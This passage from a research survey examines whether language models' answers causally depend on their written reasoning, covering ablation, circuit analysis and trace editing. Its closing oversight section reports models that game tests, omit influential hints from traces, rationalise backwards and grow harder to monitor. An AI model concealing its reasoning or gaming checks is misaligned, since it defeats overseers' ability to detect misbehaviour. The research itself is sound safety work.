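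One would expect removal to cost at least as much as the direct contribution, since later layers may also need what the layer provides. For most layers and prompts, it cost less. The reason is that

total effect = direct effect + effect through later layers

and the later layers partly compensated. When the researchers removed attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less.

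Suppose, with invented numbers, that layer 18 adds 3 to the answer's logit. If removing it makes layer 20 add 1 more and the MLPs subtract 1 less, the logit falls by only 1. Layer 20 behaves like a backup, but the MLPs only reduce their suppression of the answer. An answer can therefore survive an ablation partly through reduced suppression, which doesn't require a spare copy of the removed computation.

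The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network and might be expected to teach it to cope with damage. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and other later studies observed compensation in attention layers.

Something similar happens in undamaged networks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring outputs was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The pattern did not appear between layers further apart, or in GPT-2 or the Phi models.

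When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's reversal of that output changed roughly in proportion. Suppose a layer writes 10 units in some direction and the next removes 3. Ablating the first layer also removes most of the reversal, so the net change is closer to 7 units than to 10. This effect is part of the network's normal operation, although it looks like self-repair.

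Such corrections may complicate experiments on reasoning in particular, because mathematical traces are often long and contain many numbers, punctuation marks and line breaks. In Llama 3.1 8B, corrections were more frequent at those tokens than at ordinary words, and each additional 1,000 tokens of context added roughly one correction per token.

### Dispensable but still in use

A model can also perform better without a component that influences its answers. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models to reason in internal vectors, and disrupted the usual order of training for one of them. Removing that model's reasoning vectors raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 30.8% to 39.1%.

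They then ran the model on a different problem and copied in all the reasoning vectors from the original one. This moved the output strongly back towards the original answer, more than copying the vectors at the question's positions did. The reasoning vectors therefore influenced the answer when present, even though the model did better without them.

On a task that required following links in a graph, removing the vectors made almost no difference to most of the models, and copying them in had no effect. Both results indicate that the models bypassed the vectors. Showing that direct answers and reasoned answers use different routes also requires both kinds of test.

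### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even complete access to a network may not lead to a single explanation. Several groups have described how language models add, and their accounts sound different. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating the helices of the two numbers. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that computes several remainders of the sum in parallel. For 6 + 8, it computes a remainder of 4 for division by 5 and 4 for division by 10, and combines remainders like these to get 14.

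These could be different mechanisms in different models, or partly the same mechanism described differently. The last digit of a number is its remainder after division by 10, so the precise path in Claude computes the same quantity as one of the remainders Goodfire reported. A helix could represent both the last digit, as a position around a circle, and the rough size, as a distance along a line.

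Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how serious this problem can get in a network small enough to search completely. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Logic gates can do this in several ways, for example:

(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

If both inputs are 1, the two bracketed terms are both 1 in the first formula and both 0 in the second. Both formulas output 0, but their intermediate values differ, so the formulas are incompatible accounts of what a neuron computes.

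The researchers ran every possible part of the network on its own, and 85 of these circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then assigned a logic gate to each neuron and found that the average circuit allowed about 536 consistent interpretations. Starting from a formula and looking for it in the network didn't produce a unique explanation either, because both formulas they tested fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000.

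Multiple explanations fit partly because the network contains many overlapping circuits that are each sufficient to produce the answer, and partly because there is too little evidence to choose between them. XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so there are few observations that could rule out an explanation. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions.

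Language tasks have far more possible inputs than XOR, which should rule out many explanations, but language models also have far more components to combine. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Those layers were also tiny, so this is only weak evidence about large models.

In studies of reasoning, a circuit that reproduces the behaviour is therefore sufficient, but it may not be the only one. To call it *the* mechanism, researchers would also need to show that the parts left out have no effect, and that rival interpretations fail some test that theirs passes. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, since several may be equally small. Méloux and colleagues point out that it may not matter that several explanations work if the aim is only to predict or control the model.

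### The same mistake, but not the same fix

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 1,300 prompts, each asking how many items were in a list of 3 to 15. Qwen2.5-32B counted every ten-item list of common words correctly but only 5% of the eleven-item lists, for which it tended to answer 12. Gemma 2 27B also tended to replace odd numbers with nearby even ones. Llama 3.1 70B instead almost always counted too low, and OLMo 2 32B favoured a few middle-sized numbers.

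Qwen and Gemma looked alike to a probe too, which could read the true count in 85% of Qwen's wrong answers and 90% of Gemma's. The researchers then tried two corrections on lists of odd length. One reversed a late MLP's output at half strength, and the other pushed the residual stream towards the right answer:

| Model | Errors corrected by reversing the MLP | Errors corrected by pushing the residual stream |
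|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 5.5% | 28% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 28% | not tested |

Neither intervention is a real repair, because each also makes correct answers wrong. In Qwen2.5-32B, reversing the MLP corrected 84 answers but broke 182. In Gemma, pushing the residual stream cut accuracy from 100% to 35% on lists the model had counted correctly.

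The different responses suggest that a late MLP contributes more to the error in Qwen than in Gemma. This isn't proof, because Gemma's wrong numbers might have a larger lead, as Phi-4's wrong signs did. The researchers had also predicted, from how Mistral's wrong answers were spread out, that reversing the MLP would hardly help in that model, but it succeeded more often there than in the other three.

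Models in the same family can also differ, as the smaller Gemma 2 9B doesn't make the odd-to-even error. A fix found in one model therefore has to be tested again in another, even if both make the same mistakes.

Writing out the items before answering almost eliminated the errors in Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2 27B, with 98–100% accuracy on both odd and even lengths. It also worked for OLMo, which had initially made different errors. Written steps can evidently correct mistakes that respond differently to internal edits, so we can infer little about the cause of an error from whether reasoning corrects it.

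### Repeating layers or writing steps

Repeating some layers within one forward pass can replace a written reasoning step, as in the back-patching experiments on two-hop questions. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-Time Versatility of LLMs* (Štefánik, Kadlčík et al., 2026) compared repeated layers with written steps in seven models, using 980 questions from 49 subjects of MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

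For each subject, they searched for layers to repeat or skip, using ten example questions to find the combination that gave the right answers the highest probability. The weights stayed the same. Used on every question, these altered passes did worse than the ordinary pass in five of the seven models. They were more useful as an alternative that the model could fall back on:

| Method | Average accuracy |
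|---|---|
| Ordinary direct answer | 66.0% |
| Chain of thought | 69.2% |
| Chain of thought, or the altered pass when clearly more confident | 71.2% |
| Ideal choice among direct answer, altered pass and chain of thought | 81.6% |

Štefánik and colleagues conclude that repeated layers and written reasoning succeed on different questions. The 81.6% figure overstates this difference, because three attempts will solve more questions between them than one would, even if they differ only by luck. The gain from 69.2% to 71.2% is better evidence, since the researchers chose between answers without knowing which was right. There was a gain in four of the seven models. A second chain of thought with the same confidence rule might have done as well, and testing this would show whether repeating layers adds anything beyond another attempt.

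The largest gains came on grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, with a distilled R1 model of 7 billion parameters. It solved 27.1% of the puzzles with an ordinary pass, 42.9% with layers chosen for each puzzle, and 54.0% when the answer was decided by a vote across fifteen such choices. Written reasoning hardly helped on these puzzles, but the model never finished its reasoning within the limit, so the result doesn't show how much a complete chain would help. Qwen3-8B, which already solved 73.3%, did slightly worse with altered layers.

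The helpful changes usually involved running a short block of early or middle layers one extra time. The researchers asked whether a chain of thought changes the residual stream in the same way. They sampled several continuations of the same partial reasoning and examined the point where successful and unsuccessful ones first diverged. At the depth of the repeated block, the chain's updates resembled the change from a helpful extra pass, with a cosine similarity about 0.17 higher than for mismatched questions.

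But harmful extra passes resembled the chain just as much as helpful ones, and the resemblance was no stronger in chains that reached the right answer. The resemblance probably arises only because the same layers tend to write similar things whenever they run. This is reasonable evidence that successful reasoning isn't just a written version of a helpful extra pass. However, the researchers only compared vectors and didn't change anything in the chains. Also, a correction that builds up gradually over many tokens might not be visible at the point where two continuations diverge.

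## When the answer does not depend on the written reasoning

A model can reach an answer without using the text it has just written. For example, it could write "17 × 6 = 102, 102 + 5 =" and still compute 107 from the question. The written steps would then be correct and readable but have no effect on the answer. This is a causal bypass of the trace. It is the reverse of the bypass discussed earlier, in which written steps let a model avoid a faulty component.

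A trace needs more than causal influence to explain an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four requirements: each step should matter to the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the steps, the trace should disclose every important cause, and the reasoning should be sound. Most experiments test only the first two. A trace can meet both and still leave out a cause, such as a hint in the prompt.

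### Cutting the trace short and editing it

The simplest way to test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning is to cut the reasoning off early and ask for the answer. If the model gives the same answer as it did with the full reasoning, it may not have needed the rest. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, did this after each step that Qwen 2.5-3B wrote on 200 GSM8K problems. The model got 1.5% right before writing anything, 2% after the first step, 14% after the second and 56% with its full reasoning. Qwen 2.5-7B showed nearly the same pattern, so on these problems neither model usually had the answer early in its reasoning.

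Editing a step seems to give the opposite result. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took traces that had led to correct answers, changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-9B then reached a wrong answer in only 3.9% of trials. They describe the reasoning on such easy tasks as decorative.

That description is too strong, because the model writes new steps after the edit and its answer may depend on those. Given "17 × 6 = 103", it can continue with "102 + 5 = 107" and base its answer on that correction. In the patching experiments described earlier, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which are close to Gemma in size, solved less than a fifth of GSM8K problems directly. Models like these need a chain of thought on GSM8K, though they can often reach the answer without relying on any particular step in it.

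### Harder tasks, more dependence

Jia and Mu repeated the test on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks that earlier models found difficult. The table gives the share of edited traces that ended in a wrong answer, with the model's normal accuracy in brackets:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
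| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| Distilled R1, 7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

They conclude that the answer depends more on the trace as a task gets harder for the model. Their best evidence comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, where every question has four options and they used the same five kinds of edits. Gemma's error rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

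Accuracy alone doesn't explain the table, though. Llama is about as accurate on GSM8K as Gemma is on BIG-Bench Hard, yet the edits led Llama to a wrong answer in 12.4% of trials and Gemma in 40.9%. The distilled R1 model is even less accurate on GSM8K, but the edits hardly affected it. Jia and Mu suggest that its training on reasoning taught it to check its steps, which is plausible.

The kind of edit also differed between datasets. On GSM8K the researchers changed numbers and operators, while on the other two they inserted text, for instance a confident statement that a wrong option is correct. To separate the two influences, they tried both kinds of edit on GSM8K and on multistep arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task made up of long calculations:

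| Edit | Wrong answers on GSM8K | Wrong answers on multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| A changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of edit did more harm on the harder task. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of edit. But their model treats the datasets as levels of difficulty, so any other difference between the datasets counts as difficulty. In multistep arithmetic, the kind of edit made a difference of 46 percentage points.

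How hard it is to recover the right value may explain these results better than the overall difficulty of the task. In a word problem, a model can often find the original number in the question, but the result of a long bracketed expression appears nowhere else in the text, so the model has to use the edited value or redo the calculation. On two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which involve logic and counting objects, changed numbers led to wrong answers in less than 20% of trials, presumably because the model didn't need those numbers.

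Two people also checked 500 of the outputs without seeing the original labels. In a random sample, they found the edit had led to a wrong answer in 24% of BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the study's own labels. Many of the disputed cases were correct answers that the automatic scoring had missed. The human figure was 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the order of the datasets stays the same but the gap between them is smaller.

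It is less clear how often a model noticed an error rather than silently ignoring it. Another language model sorted the recovered answers into these two groups, but the share it labelled as silent ranged from 4% to 89% across four versions of its instructions.

### A stated answer can override the steps

Many benchmark solutions end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24", which can make the last steps seem more important than they are when researchers edit the solutions. Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B finished GSM8K solutions and asked for the answer. Corrupting the steps in the last third of a solution cut accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third had no effect. When Garcia removed the sentence that stated the answer, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%.

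The most direct test kept every step correct and changed only the stated answer. In 500 trials, Qwen 2.5-3B followed the wrong stated answer 63% of the time and gave the right one 28% of the time. It could solve only 6% of the problems without any solution to read, so the steps were clearly useful to it when nothing contradicted them. A separate experiment with 300 problems per condition varied the steps and the stated answer independently:

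| Steps | Accuracy with the right answer stated | Accuracy with a wrong answer stated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted | 95% | 2% |

When the model read solutions it had written itself, it still followed a wrong final sentence in 69% of trials, so it wasn't just deferring to someone else's text. The effect depended heavily on position. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the solution, but only 2% of the time when the same answer came before the question.

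Larger models followed the wrong answer less often. Three 7-billion-parameter models followed it in 98–100% of trials, Phi-4 in 30% and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1%. Part of this difference arises because two of the 7B models were tested with a more forceful final sentence. With the milder wording, the rate for Qwen 2.5 models still fell with size, from 59% at 7B to 6% at 14B and 1% at 32B.

A model given a finished solution can reasonably repeat the answer stated in it, and doing so doesn't show that the steps were useless while the model was writing them. Steps also matter more when no answer is stated. One test used 60 artificial problems whose solutions defined their quantities early and never stated the result. Corrupting the first third of each solution cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third cut it only to 70%.

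### Which editing studies this weakens

Garcia aims the criticism mainly at *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, where Lanham and colleagues truncated and corrupted reasoning to see whether the answer changed. Garcia ran a version of their protocol with other data and models, and the last steps at first seemed the most important. When the stated answer was removed, the largest drop came from the middle steps and was only 6 points.

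The criticism applies to conclusions about which step matters, but less directly to the original experiments than Garcia implies. When Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake, they had the model rewrite the rest of the reasoning from that point, so any answer stated at the end came from the model's own continuation.

In other experiments, the model may be copying an answer already written in the reasoning. Zhang, Lin and colleagues patched pentagon and hexagon traces that all ended by stating the answer, so their result is weak evidence about whether the model uses the earlier steps. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* edits the numbers in a step and then forces an immediate answer, so it could also overestimate the importance of steps that contain the final result.

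Jia and Mu's design mostly avoids the problem because it deletes the original ending. Edits near the start of a trace caused wrong answers more often than edits near the end (33.5% against 22.5%), the reverse of Garcia's first result. Even edits that confidently stated a wrong number misled Gemma on only 6.5% of GSM8K trials. The difference from Garcia's 63% probably has less to do with the models than with the room for further reasoning, since a model that keeps writing can still correct a false statement.

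### Patching the reasoning layer by layer

Editing the text can't locate the layers where the reasoning has its effect. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, tried to measure this by replacing vectors at the reasoning tokens, one layer at a time, with vectors from a prompt that contained no reasoning. They recorded how far the log-probability of a given answer fell, and call this fall R. They then replaced the same number of randomly chosen vectors outside the reasoning and recorded the fall C. Apart from safeguards against very small numbers, their CoT Mediation Index is

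CMI = max(0, R − C) / (R + C)

If the reasoning patch lowers the log-probability by 3 and the control patch lowers it by 1, the index is 2/4, or 0.5. If both lower it by 3, the index is 0, even though the answer depends on the reasoning positions. A low index therefore doesn't establish a bypass. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also caution that by a late layer, attention may already have copied the useful information from the reasoning to other positions.

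They report these results on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Models and questions | "Reasoning" in the prompt | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that combine several facts) | 11 models, 20 questions | Facts and sub-questions from the dataset | Layer averages from 0 to 0.123 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 10 questions, with a true and a false answer to each | Only "Let's think step by step" | At most 0.009 |
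| GSM8K | DialoGPT-large, 20 problems | A supplied solution | 0 to 0.868, depending on the problem |

The low TruthfulQA scores show only that replacing the vectors of one stock phrase hardly affects the answer. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues interpret the result as a nearly complete bypass, but the prompts contained no reasoning that a model could bypass.

The other two results also can't show whether models ignore their own reasoning, because the researchers supplied the text. On StrategyQA, Phi-4-mini-reasoning had an average index of 0.082, against 0.0065 for the much larger Phi-4. The researchers attribute the difference to training on reasoning, but they compared only one pair of models, which also differ in other ways, on 20 questions. The entries for Phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, which suggests a copying error.

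The researchers suggest that GSM8K problems needing more computation have a higher index, but the individual scores don't show this clearly. For example, the problem with the second-lowest baseline probability for the right answer had an index of 0. DialoGPT-large is also an old chatbot model whose highest probability for a correct answer was below 1%, so its results are weak evidence about models that can solve such problems.

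The control is also flawed. Both prompts begin with the question, so the question's vectors are identical in the two runs. Control patches at those positions change nothing, which makes C too small. Most reasoning positions in a long solution have no matching token in the shorter prompt, and the description of the method doesn't explain what the researchers inserted there.

Comparing the reasoning with other positions is still a good idea. A convincing comparison would use reasoning the model wrote itself and take the replacement vectors from another problem whose trace has the same length and layout.

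### When the sub-answers form

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. A typical problem reads "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". After three worked examples, the model writes a chain that restates the equations, derives B = 5, substitutes this into the first equation and ends with A = 6. Problems of the same type share a layout, so each token in one has an exact counterpart in the others.

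The researchers first trained a linear probe for every position and layer to read the values of A and B. No calculation in the test problems had appeared in the training problems, so the probes couldn't score well by memorising them. Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, the best probe read A correctly 17.9% of the time and B 50.5%. Once it was writing, accuracy rose to at least 97% for A and 100% for B, and each value became readable a few tokens before it appeared in the text.

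Nine models from several families gave similar results on this type of problem. In six of them, probe accuracy for the final answer A before the chain was 17.8% or 17.9%, which is probably the score for always guessing the most common digit. The probes therefore found no sign of A in most models at that point. They could partly predict the intermediate value B, with 29–67% accuracy depending on the model.

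When a problem contained an unnecessary equation, the probes never read its value with more than 44% accuracy. The models apparently computed mainly what they were about to use.

Kudo and colleagues then replaced the vectors of one equation, in four neighbouring layers at a time, with those from a different problem. Patching an equation in the chain could change the final answer to the other problem's, but patching one in the original question had little effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the step "B = 5" depended mainly on the restated "B = 2 + 3" just before it. Patching the same equation in the question made almost no difference, although it had a weak effect in some other model families.

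This is good evidence that the models compute these sub-answers as they write and then use them, but the setup favoured that result. The researchers kept the text fixed, so the chain already read "A = 1 + 5, A =" when the model gave its final answer, and only one addition remained. The nearest copy of the numbers is the natural place to read them from. The worked examples also showed the models which steps to write.

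### Answers that exist before the reasoning

The probes in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, described earlier, could also read the answer from the network before the first reasoning token, and steering the model along the probes' directions could change its final answer. But as Kudo and colleagues point out, this early readout worked for questions such as whether a statement about sports is plausible. The probe performed poorly on a logical deduction task, which requires several steps.

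Differences between the tasks therefore explain much of the apparent conflict. A model can judge in one pass whether a basketball player is likely to have taken a penalty kick, because it only has to recall two facts and compare them. It can't easily solve a chain of equations in one pass. Garcia's truncation test fits this pattern, since GSM8K problems usually need several calculations and the models rarely had the answer after one step.

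A question's difficulty is only a rough guide to whether the model has an answer before it starts reasoning, because the prompt can supply an answer to a hard question. Barez and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a user asked a trigonometry question that was too hard for the model to calculate directly and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation with an intermediate value of 0.8, which it had worked out backwards from the 4.

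A model may have an answer before it starts writing and still derive it again in its written reasoning, so an early answer doesn't prove that the model bypasses the text. When the early answer does determine the final one, it can reach the answer position directly, regardless of what the trace says, or it can lead the model to write false premises from which the answer follows.

In the second case, an editing test would show that the answer depends on the text. If the model has invented the premise that the basketball player plays soccer, correcting that sentence may well change the conclusion. The written reasoning would then help cause the answer but still give a misleading account of why the model reached it.

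### What this means for oversight

A trace can give a monitor useful information even when the answer doesn't depend on it, though Jia and Mu argue that such a trace gives none. Suppose a model writes that it will alter a test so that its faulty code appears to pass, and then does so. The sentence is a useful warning even if the model would have altered the test without writing it. Causal dependence matters more when a trace shows no harmful plan, because the absence of a plan is reassuring only if the model would have had to write one down.

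Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, the text may not reveal why it gave that answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about process, such as which steps a model took, from questions about influence, which concern why it gave an answer. A model may have to write out a calculation to complete it, and the trace may show every step without mentioning the hint that determined the result.

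Omissions like this are common in tests designed to find them. According to figures that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They note that such tests can overstate the problem. They also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 21.7% relied on the written reasoning as an account of the model's computation.

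Reading traces is still worthwhile. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025) says this could be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than watching actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining it with other safety methods, because reading traces misses some misbehaviour and may become less reliable as development methods change.

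More recent tests suggest that this is happening. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make these models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

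Models can solve some mathematics problems without writing out their reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's results, reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, but the increase is large.

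OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps explain the trend. Base models that predict text better also reason better without visible text, and some architectural changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can separately increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI expects traces to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, already reports that the model's traces contain less evidence of misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

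If a task's difficulty for the model partly determines whether the model needs written reasoning, then models will need it for fewer tasks as they get better at answering directly. They can already answer directly on problems well beyond the two- and three-step questions used in most experiments on direct answers. But a model that can solve a problem without writing may still use its steps when it has written them, which is why OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. To find out how often frontier models ignore their written reasoning, researchers would have to edit or patch those models' traces. Most of the causal experiments above used models with at most 34 billion parameters.
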